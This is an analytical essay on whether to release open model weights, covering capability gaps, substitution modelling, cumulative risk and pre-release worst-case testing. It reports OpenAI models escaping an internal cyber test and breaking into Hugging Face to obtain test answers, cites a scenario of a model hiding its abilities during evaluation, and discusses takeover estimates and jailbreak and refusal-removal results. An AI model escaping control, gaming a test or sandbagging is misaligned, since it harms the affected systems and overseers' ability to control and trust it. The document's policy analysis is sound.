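### How far open models trail closed ones

The objection is more convincing if substitutes arrive quickly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

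The estimate is based mainly on tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

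Measures of general ability give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch AI's estimate in 2024 was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Open substitutes can also be cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, and on The Last Ones it performed worse than a mid-range Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

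These gaps are averages over skills that testers know how to measure, so they are weak evidence about when a substitute will appear for a skill they haven't discovered. AISI's results cover only cyber skills, not biology.

### The invented example with a substitute

In the earlier invented example, an open model with a missed capability causes a loss of 360 over 36 months. The benefit of publishing is 18, so publishing is worthwhile only if p, the probability of a missed capability, is below 5%.

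Now suppose an equally dangerous substitute arrives after six months. Attackers could use it to do the remaining 30 months of harm anyway, so the release adds only 60 to the harm. If the benefit is still 18, the highest acceptable p rises to 30%.

But the substitute may also replace the model's benefits. If honest users can use the substitute for everything they would have done with the original, releasing the original adds only six months of benefit, or 3 units, and the limit returns to 5%.

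| What the substitute replaces | Added benefit | Added loss if the capability exists | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because none arrives | 18 | 360 | 5% |
| The harm only | 18 | 60 | 30% |
| The harm and the benefit | 3 | 60 | 5% |

The limit returns to 5% because the model brings 0.5 units of benefit and up to 10 of harm every month, so shortening the periods of benefit and harm equally doesn't change the ratio. A substitute therefore weakens the case for caution only if it helps attackers more than it helps everyone else. A stolen model that circulates among criminals does this, but a rival's open model usually doesn't, because honest users can download it too.

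The comparison with hosting changes in a similar way. If the substitute replaces only the harm, the limit below which publishing is better than hosting rises from about 2.4% to 20%. If the substitute also replaces the benefits of both the hosted and the open version, the limit rises only to about 3.3%.

A substitute may also be less useful to attackers than the original. If it is 80% as useful, a fifth of the later harm still depends on the original model. The added loss is then 120, so with the full benefit of 18, the acceptable p is 15%.

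### Commey's model of who is delayed

A rival's open model reaches everyone at about the same time, but people can find other substitutes at very different speeds. Commey builds a mathematical model around this difference. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted or gated service
- defenders first, in which selected defenders get the model early and the weights become public later
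- safeguarded open weights, published at once with default safeguards
- minimally restricted open weights, published at once with few safeguards

If a developer withholds a model's weights, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or large criminal groups, can steal, copy or build a substitute. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain open software, can also look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

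In the baseline, withholding the weights delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers. Sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70, so the attackers wait about 13 months on average and the defenders about 17. After a year without the weights, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance.

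The result depends on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes for the model. If attackers found them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publishing the weights would add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, publication can help them more than it helps defenders if the model is much better for attack than for defence.

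Commey ranks the policies by adding up each one's benefits over time, then subtracting the harm from both kinds of attacker and a one-time penalty for irreversibility. In the baseline, this penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones, in units that have no meaning outside the model.

The case for releasing a model's weights is stronger when attackers can find a substitute quickly. If the developer withholds the weights, attackers do more harm the sooner they find a substitute. Their search speed makes no difference if the weights are public, because they then have the capability from the start.

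In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates how fast attackers must be before release becomes better than control. With the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, the formula is:

critical rate = 0.35 × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the amount by which release would be worse than control if attackers never found a substitute, divided by all the harm those attackers would do if they had the capability from the first day. If θ is 0.5, release is better when attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, release is better only when they need less than about four months on average.

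Sometimes no critical rate exists. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversibility cost is large enough, θ reaches 1 and controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If the other benefits of openness are large enough, release is better even if those attackers never find one.

The defenders-first policy gives the chosen defenders a useful head start only if they protect their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. In the baseline, a representative defender has about a 60% chance of doing this with a six-month head start and 70% with a year. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, the chance with a one-year head start falls to 11%.

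Commey ran the full model for the baseline and then for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, recording which policy came out best each time.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defenders first | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

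The defenders-first policy narrowly wins in the baseline, with a head start of about 21 months. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

The 43.6% is the share of combinations, within ranges that Commey chose, in which safeguarded open weights are best. It is not the probability that they are the right policy. The shares depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it nearly matches safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

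Opportunistic misuse affects the result more than the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. When the combinations are grouped by how fast sophisticated attackers are relative to defenders, it comes out ahead in 25.3% of the slowest quarter and 12.9% of the fastest. The size of the benefits from openness also matters a lot.

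Commey describes the inputs as illustrative, and nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes. AISI's gap of four to seven months doesn't measure this either, because it compares release dates. An attacker may need longer to get a new open model working, or may steal a better model sooner. The gap also isn't evidence that attackers are faster than defenders, since both can download the same model on the same day.

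Commey's model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy. It does show that even if withholding weights would delay sophisticated attackers only briefly, that alone does not justify publishing them, because the decision also depends on what everyone else would do with them.

### Small risks that add up

Even if a developer calls the marginal risk of each model release small, the total risk can become large. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning for successive open releases.

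Each open release permanently raises the level of risk against which developers compare the next one, because a published model stays available. A hosted model can raise that level too, but it falls again if the provider withdraws the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous one, and calls the practice "a slippery slope".

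Judging each release by its marginal risk can also leave harm that is attributed to no developer. Suppose two companies plan to publish models with the same dangerous capability, one now and the other in six months, and outside defences will make the capability harmless in three years. Suppose also that the total harm would be 360 units. If only the first company held back, the harm would fall by 60. If only the second held back, it would not fall at all. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even though there would be no harm if both held back.

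*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do the same. Some companies already compare themselves with rivals when making release decisions. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's safety framework allows such comparisons, while Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats them as important but not sufficient.

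Risk doesn't always accumulate. A tenth open model that can do only what the other nine can gives attackers almost nothing new. The 2025 report also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use many different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in total risk hard to notice. Regulators could reduce this problem by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, and limiting the total increase.

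### Capabilities that no open model has yet

When a model is the first to acquire a dangerous capability, no other model can substitute for it. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, which was about to become one of the strongest open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, a program that lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

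Kimi K3 also got less far through The Last Ones than the strongest American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Publishing the weights of one of those American models that month would have given attackers a skill that neither of these leading open models had shown. The average gap between open and closed models would have been little reason to think the release safe, and AISI had already warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match the latest advances.

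Closed models may not keep their lead for long. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another set of long cyber tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular still found that the best closed models had a clear advantage on the hardest tests.

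Even a few months' delay can be useful if defenders have access to the stronger closed models and use the time to fix flaws before attackers get an open equivalent. AISI sees the gap between closed and open models mainly as time to prepare. If nobody prepares, withholding the weights still prevents harm during the delay, but attackers will find the same weaknesses once they have an open equivalent.

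Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring. One that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them can have lighter checks. This seems sensible for missed capabilities too. A developer can't list the skills its tests have missed, but a model among the most capable is more likely to be the first to have such a skill.

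### Attackers with few other routes

A state agency that already has an equally capable model gains little from a company's release, but someone with no money or technical training may gain a great deal. Commey assumes that opportunistic attackers find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the full capability.

These attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves if someone else has already published a version without them. This is a reason to doubt one of Commey's baseline figures, that default safeguards would prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. The safeguards may deter people who use the official version, but they don't stop anyone who has found an altered copy. If altered copies are easy to find, the benefit of safeguarded open weights over minimally restricted ones will be smaller than the baseline implies.

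Whether withholding weights delays low-skilled attackers also depends on what they could use instead. If they would have to steal or build a model, they will probably be unable to, and withholding the weights may keep the capability from them for years. If a comparable open model is already available, they can download it. The objection that attackers will use a substitute is therefore most convincing when the substitute is public and easy to use, but such a substitute also provides much of the benefit that the new model would offer.

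Commey proposes that reviewers of a release name the groups it would affect, list the other ways each group could get the capability, and estimate how much the release would add for each group by a stated date. A developer that cites a substitute to justify a release should also test that substitute alongside its own model, with the safeguards removed from both. If the substitute already has open weights, nobody can withdraw it, so the comparison will remain valid. A forecast that a rival will publish a similar model within six months is much weaker evidence, because the rival may change its plans after the developer has made the capability permanently available.

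## What is lost by withholding weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights denies them to everyone, including hospitals, researchers and the people who defend computer networks. If the model is harmless, these groups lose the use of the weights with no gain in safety. Critics of stricter requirements for releasing weights argue that these losses are large and that some would continue after the restriction ended.

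### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. The company's software can run code while processing an uploaded dataset, and the agent used two flaws in that step to run its own commands. It then collected login credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it uses language models to sort its security alerts.

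To find out what the agent had done, the security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried commercial hosted models, identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open model, and ran it on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

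OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruder was the group of OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal cyber test. The models were running with reduced refusals and without the filters OpenAI uses for customers, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Attackers can often work without safeguards, while honest defenders have to accept the ones their provider has chosen. If the best models are available only as hosted services, defenders may be worse equipped than attackers. In Commey's model, restrictions can also delay defenders more than attackers.

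One case can show that this happens, but not how often. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a similar experience on the newsletter's own team, but this is only a second anecdote. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a capable self-hosted model before they need it. It does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

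The case also supports having a good open model more than it supports publishing the best one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models in AISI's cyber tests but was good enough for this job. However, it was only about a month old. If Z.AI had held it back for six months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, and it is unclear whether that would have worked.

Providers that host their models can instead give approved defenders special access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident. This helps a team only if it is approved before an attack, and approval can be slow. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited about five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A small hospital would probably find it harder to get a provider's attention.

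### Dependence on a few companies

Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed the American industry and that the US government was considering action against open models. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first signers. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signers.

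The signers argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and that customers who hold the weights cannot get locked in to a single provider. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because these models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They conclude that governments should avoid a ban or premature restrictions.

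Hosted-only access could gradually entrench a few firms. A business that builds its products around one provider's model has to rewrite and retest them to switch providers. Its payments also help fund the provider's next model, while a new competitor, without published weights to start from, must train its own at enormous cost. After some years, few companies may still be able to compete.

Customers experienced this dependence in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government order. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter protesting that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, thought the episode might mark a shift towards AI as a scarce resource controlled by a few actors, which would be especially bad for Europe. The ability to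 withdraw a hosted model makes a missed capability less dangerous, but it also gives the provider and its government power over everyone who relies on the model.

A developer can publish withheld weights at any time, but the effects of withholding on the market are harder to undo. Publishing five years late does not create the companies that would have started in the meantime, which is an example of Pindyck's general point that precautions can also have irreversible costs. Still, governments can regulate or break up a dominant company, though slowly and expensively, while nobody can recall a popular model's weights after release.

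The loss also depends on how many developers withhold their weights. If one company keeps its weights private while others publish similar models, the market hardly changes. A rule that stopped all of them from publishing would have a much larger effect. Even a rule that only demanded better evidence could favour big firms, because a reliable test for a dangerous capability may cost a start-up as much as it costs a large company. Critics including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, call this danger regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

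Most parties to this dispute have money at stake. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, points out that Nvidia sells more chips when open models do well and that Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, makes its money from hosted access. The White House has also accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, while a Moonshot executive credits the model's own design. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate. The arguments may still be sound, but the number of signatories does not settle the matter.

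Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signers about competition and customers' control, and argues that forbidding American businesses to use open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would address part of the worry about regulatory capture.

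Amodei argues that wide access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. This seems right. A security team can use an open model to analyse a break-in the same afternoon, but a hospital with the same model would still have to wait for a vaccine, which limits how far the Hugging Face case generalises.

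The two sides are closer than the press coverage suggested, because the signers also call for rigorous evaluation. They differ over timing, since the signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release to determine how dangerous a model is.

### Research and data that cannot leave a site

Some research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and Tse and colleagues point out that an API alone does not give these researchers what they need. Other researchers have to retrain a model to study how its behaviour changes. Scientists also need a fixed copy of a model so that others can repeat their experiments, because a provider can change or retire a hosted model. People who speak a language with little commercial value can adapt an open model to it without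 waiting for a company to support it.

Other users could technically work through an API but are not free to send it their data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses for which open models remain important. A hospital that uses an API sends data outside its own systems, even if the provider stores none of its requests.

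These users don't always need the newest model. If other developers keep publishing weights, a hospital that runs everything on site can still use a model some months behind the best closed ones. Researchers may lose less. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) expects open weights to help safety research outside the big AI companies. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely touched the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and mostly used much smaller models. Another predicted that researchers would move to somewhat bigger ones. If the first commenter is right, developers could preserve much of the research benefit by publishing only small models.

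Greenblatt thinks open weights would be substantially less valuable for safety if companies gave outside researchers better access to private models. But companies would then choose who may study their models, and they might exclude their harshest critics.

### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander has a different reason for not restricting open weights yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that the public "hates preparing for impending threats, but loves reacting" to them afterwards, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. He thinks campaigning for precautions in advance is exhausting and usually fails, so people should save it for dangers where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late.

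Alexander argues that a hostile superintelligence would give no warning, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects the same pattern. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so that someone who mails anthrax kills two people instead of one. Alexander expects governments to panic and ban everything at that point.

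Alexander thinks open weights probably cannot last, but that they could determine whether people own their AI or depend on a corporation for it. Alexander therefore considers it worth some risk to let the defenders of openness try to make it work. This argument is partly about political effort, and it does not imply that a developer should publish its weights.

A ban after the first attack would not remove the models already in circulation. That would matter little if the ban were immediate, because the public models would be only about as dangerous as the one the attacker used. But investigators may need months to establish that an open model was involved, and governments need time to legislate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new leading open model appears every three months, each twice as useful to an attacker as the last, and that a ban takes a year. Four more models would be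 public by then, the last 16 times as useful as the one used in the attack.

The first disaster may also not be small. Alexander's main counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold one. If AI takes a year to get from one stage to the other and attempts come once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance of no attempt, and therefore no warning. With four attempts a year, the chance falls to about 2%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention. It could well do so, but a government frightened by hackers might tighten computer security and do nothing about biological viruses.

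The reaction to the Hugging Face incident gives the theory mixed support. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general also contacted the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Officials knew whom to question because OpenAI had identified its own models. After an attack with an anonymous copy of an open model, they might have nobody to subpoena.

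Supporters of open weights also have a reason to dislike this plan. If Alexander is right about the panic, the ban that follows would probably cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A moderate requirement for evidence now could restrict them less, if it prevented the disaster that would lead to the ban.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating a known danger

Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, goes further than Alexander by considering models that definitely have a dangerous capability. Greenblatt's post appeared in 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than making the models available only behind good safeguards.

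Nearly all of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts COVID's toll at about 30 million and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33% or some pandemics deadlier than COVID. Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

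If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, and would judge the release harmful if there were no other considerations.

But Greenblatt also estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people, through takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this risk by helping independent safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. A year of open releases would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced those 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000.

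An effect that small is enough to justify the release, but an equally small effect in the other direction would be an equally strong reason against it. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could speed up AI development outside the big companies, which would probably be bad. Commenters added that a state such as North Korea might fine-tune a model it could never have built, and that a wave of bioterrorism could make governments worse at handling AI. One commenter described a model that hides its abilities during the developer's tests, gets published, and then spreads on its own. In that case, a missed capability would increase the takeover risk that Greenblatt hopes open weights will reduce.

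Greenblatt thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths but does not advocate release, describing it as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt also considers it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority, and only advises people worried about AI takeover against campaigning to stop these releases. The balance would probably change once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. The July 2026 intrusion makes the second possibility look less remote than it did in 2025, although OpenAI does not report that its models copied themselves.

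The argument for releasing weights is stronger for a capability that tests may have missed than for one they have found. If there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, the expected toll falls from 100,000 deaths a year to 5,000, while the weights remain just as useful to researchers. Even so, someone who accepts all of Greenblatt's figures has good reason to test. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data could make the danger two or three times smaller. Safety researchers would lose very little from its removal. Greenblatt also considers it unacceptable for a company to publish weights without a serious evaluation.

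### A delay compared with a permanent refusal

In the earlier invented example, publishing the weights brings a benefit of 18 over 36 months, and hosting the model brings 10. Suppose the developer wrongly suspects that the model is dangerous. If it hosts the model for six months and then publishes the weights, the mistake reduces the benefit by about 1.3. If it never publishes them, the mistake reduces the benefit by 8, six times as much, unless a rival soon publishes a similar model.

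Those averages do not show the loss to people for whom a hosted model is no substitute. A hospital that cannot send its records outside gets nothing from the hosted version, however good it is. Releasing the weights in December is too late for a security team that needed them during an attack in July.

A false alarm, in which a harmless model is withheld, is less likely to be discovered than a missed capability. An attack may reveal a missed capability, but no such event follows when a harmless model stays private. People who never had the weights may not know what they would have done with them, whereas customers who lost Fable 5 in June could say exactly what they were missing.

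Fixing the length of the delay in advance would reduce the losses from false alarms. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favors having open models trail the best closed ones by a year or two. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber skills, four to seven months, is already well short of that. If open models caught up, the paper proposes requiring a "responsible disclosure" period, a practice borrowed from computer security, during which defenders could use the model, perhaps through an API, before the weights became public. The people who would otherwise lose most from the delay would also need access during this period. Hugging Face could have used a model during such a period only if it already had access and the provider's safeguards let it submit the attack log.

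## What developers test before publishing weights

Delaying a release is useful only if the developer spends the time finding out what its model can do. Testing only the finished model is not enough if the developer plans to publish the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and train the model to be better at dangerous tasks. A few developers now try both themselves before release.

### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

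OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. One of the company's tests of the model was a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The finished model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20% after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology.

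Refusals can also fail when nobody has changed the weights. Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models from a group of Swiss public institutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, report that the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests on a standard test, but 31.5% with human-written jailbreaks. They regard the models' limited ability, more than their refusals, as the main defence against misuse.

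In worst-case testing, the developer removes the model's safeguards and trains up its dangerous abilities, as a capable attacker might, then tests the result, so the test doesn't rely on refusals. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without such tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities and may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that only improve the finished model's scores.

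### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could improve gpt-oss considerably but could not have built it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, OpenAI produced a version that almost never refused requests, and trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking. It kept these versions private.

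OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) in biology, and with those of its own closed model o3 in both fields. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", a level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. The specially trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology. The ordinary version without a browser had a smaller lead,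 and on most tests another open model already scored at or near its level.

OpenAI gave the model extra cyber training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its score on harder, professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. It did worse than o3 on these harder challenges, and neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

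OpenAI also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published source code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The company concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available but did not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights, as did factors such as the available safeguards and the ways an attack might happen. The study does not give a score that would have stopped the release.

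### What the study could have missed

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well short of dangerous. But o3 had already matched a top team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Because gpt-oss scored about as well as o3, its margin of safety may have been small.

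OpenAI lists several ways it may have underestimated the model. Its training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. It gave the model only basic tools and did not try adding back the hazardous material it had filtered from the original training data. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack, so they could not show whether someone would succeed at the whole attack.

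The cyber result may also age badly, because anyone can add software that helps the model manage its time and keep going.

GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, shows how much further training can add. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, which is the training done after the main training run. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), citing the card, reports that the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2's weights had by then been public for about two months. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would have badly underestimated what a well-equipped team could soon make from the same base.

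Few attackers have Z.AI's staff and computers, but OpenAI also assumed a strong attacker and found almost no gain from cyber training. The two results differ enough that a developer cannot safely estimate the benefit of extra training from results on someone else's model, and has to try the training on its own model.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models in its study the same special training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

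### The tests of Inkling and Apertus

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing them in 2026. Its staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. The staff also tested how the models responded to harmful requests in 17 languages, with text, images and audio. Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users.

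Thinking Machines also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and these did about as well as existing open models on its weapons and cyber tests. This is less demanding than OpenAI's test, because the company describes training the versions to comply but does not mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. It published its conclusions without the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparison was.

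The Apertus team gave its safety reviewers the power to block a release, even over a single risk if it was both likely and severe. Its head of safety made a recommendation on each candidate. The reviewers tested the models with and without refusals, in five languages. Three Swiss organisations also received early access: the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

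The Apertus models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons after their refusals were removed. None of the recipes the team examined contained enough information to build the weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for attacks and much less useful than other common open models. Xu and colleagues do not report separately what Spiez Laboratory concluded.

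The Apertus team left biological and nuclear weapons out of its main weapons scenario because a person working at home would lack the equipment or materials. The team considers this exclusion reasonable for medium-sized models, and the larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights. But the scenario also leaves out an attacker with access to a laboratory, who may be the person most able to use a missed biological capability. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the two Apertus models answered 53.5% and 56.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the older open model Llama 3.3.

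| | gpt-oss (2025) | Inkling (2026) | Apertus 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | SecureBio | Four organisations | Three organisations |
| Tests with refusals removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training to increase dangerous abilities | Yes, in biology and cyber | None described | None described |
| What would have blocked release | No score named in the study | A material increase in risk over existing open models, with no published cut-off | One likely and severe risk, judged by private criteria |

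The Apertus team keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help people with bad intentions, though it offers the review report on request. The reason is sensible, but readers of the public report cannot check how dangerous a result would have had to be to stop the release.

All three developers relied partly on showing that their model was no more dangerous than open models already available to download. This comparison is a fair way to estimate marginal risk but is less useful for finding a missed capability. If a test cannot detect a dangerous skill, the new model may score the same as the old ones even though only the new one has it. The older models may not have had worst-case testing either, in which case nobody knows what an attacker could get from them. Thinking Machines tried to look beyond scores by asking whether Inkling's image and audio features, or the ease of customising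 it, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

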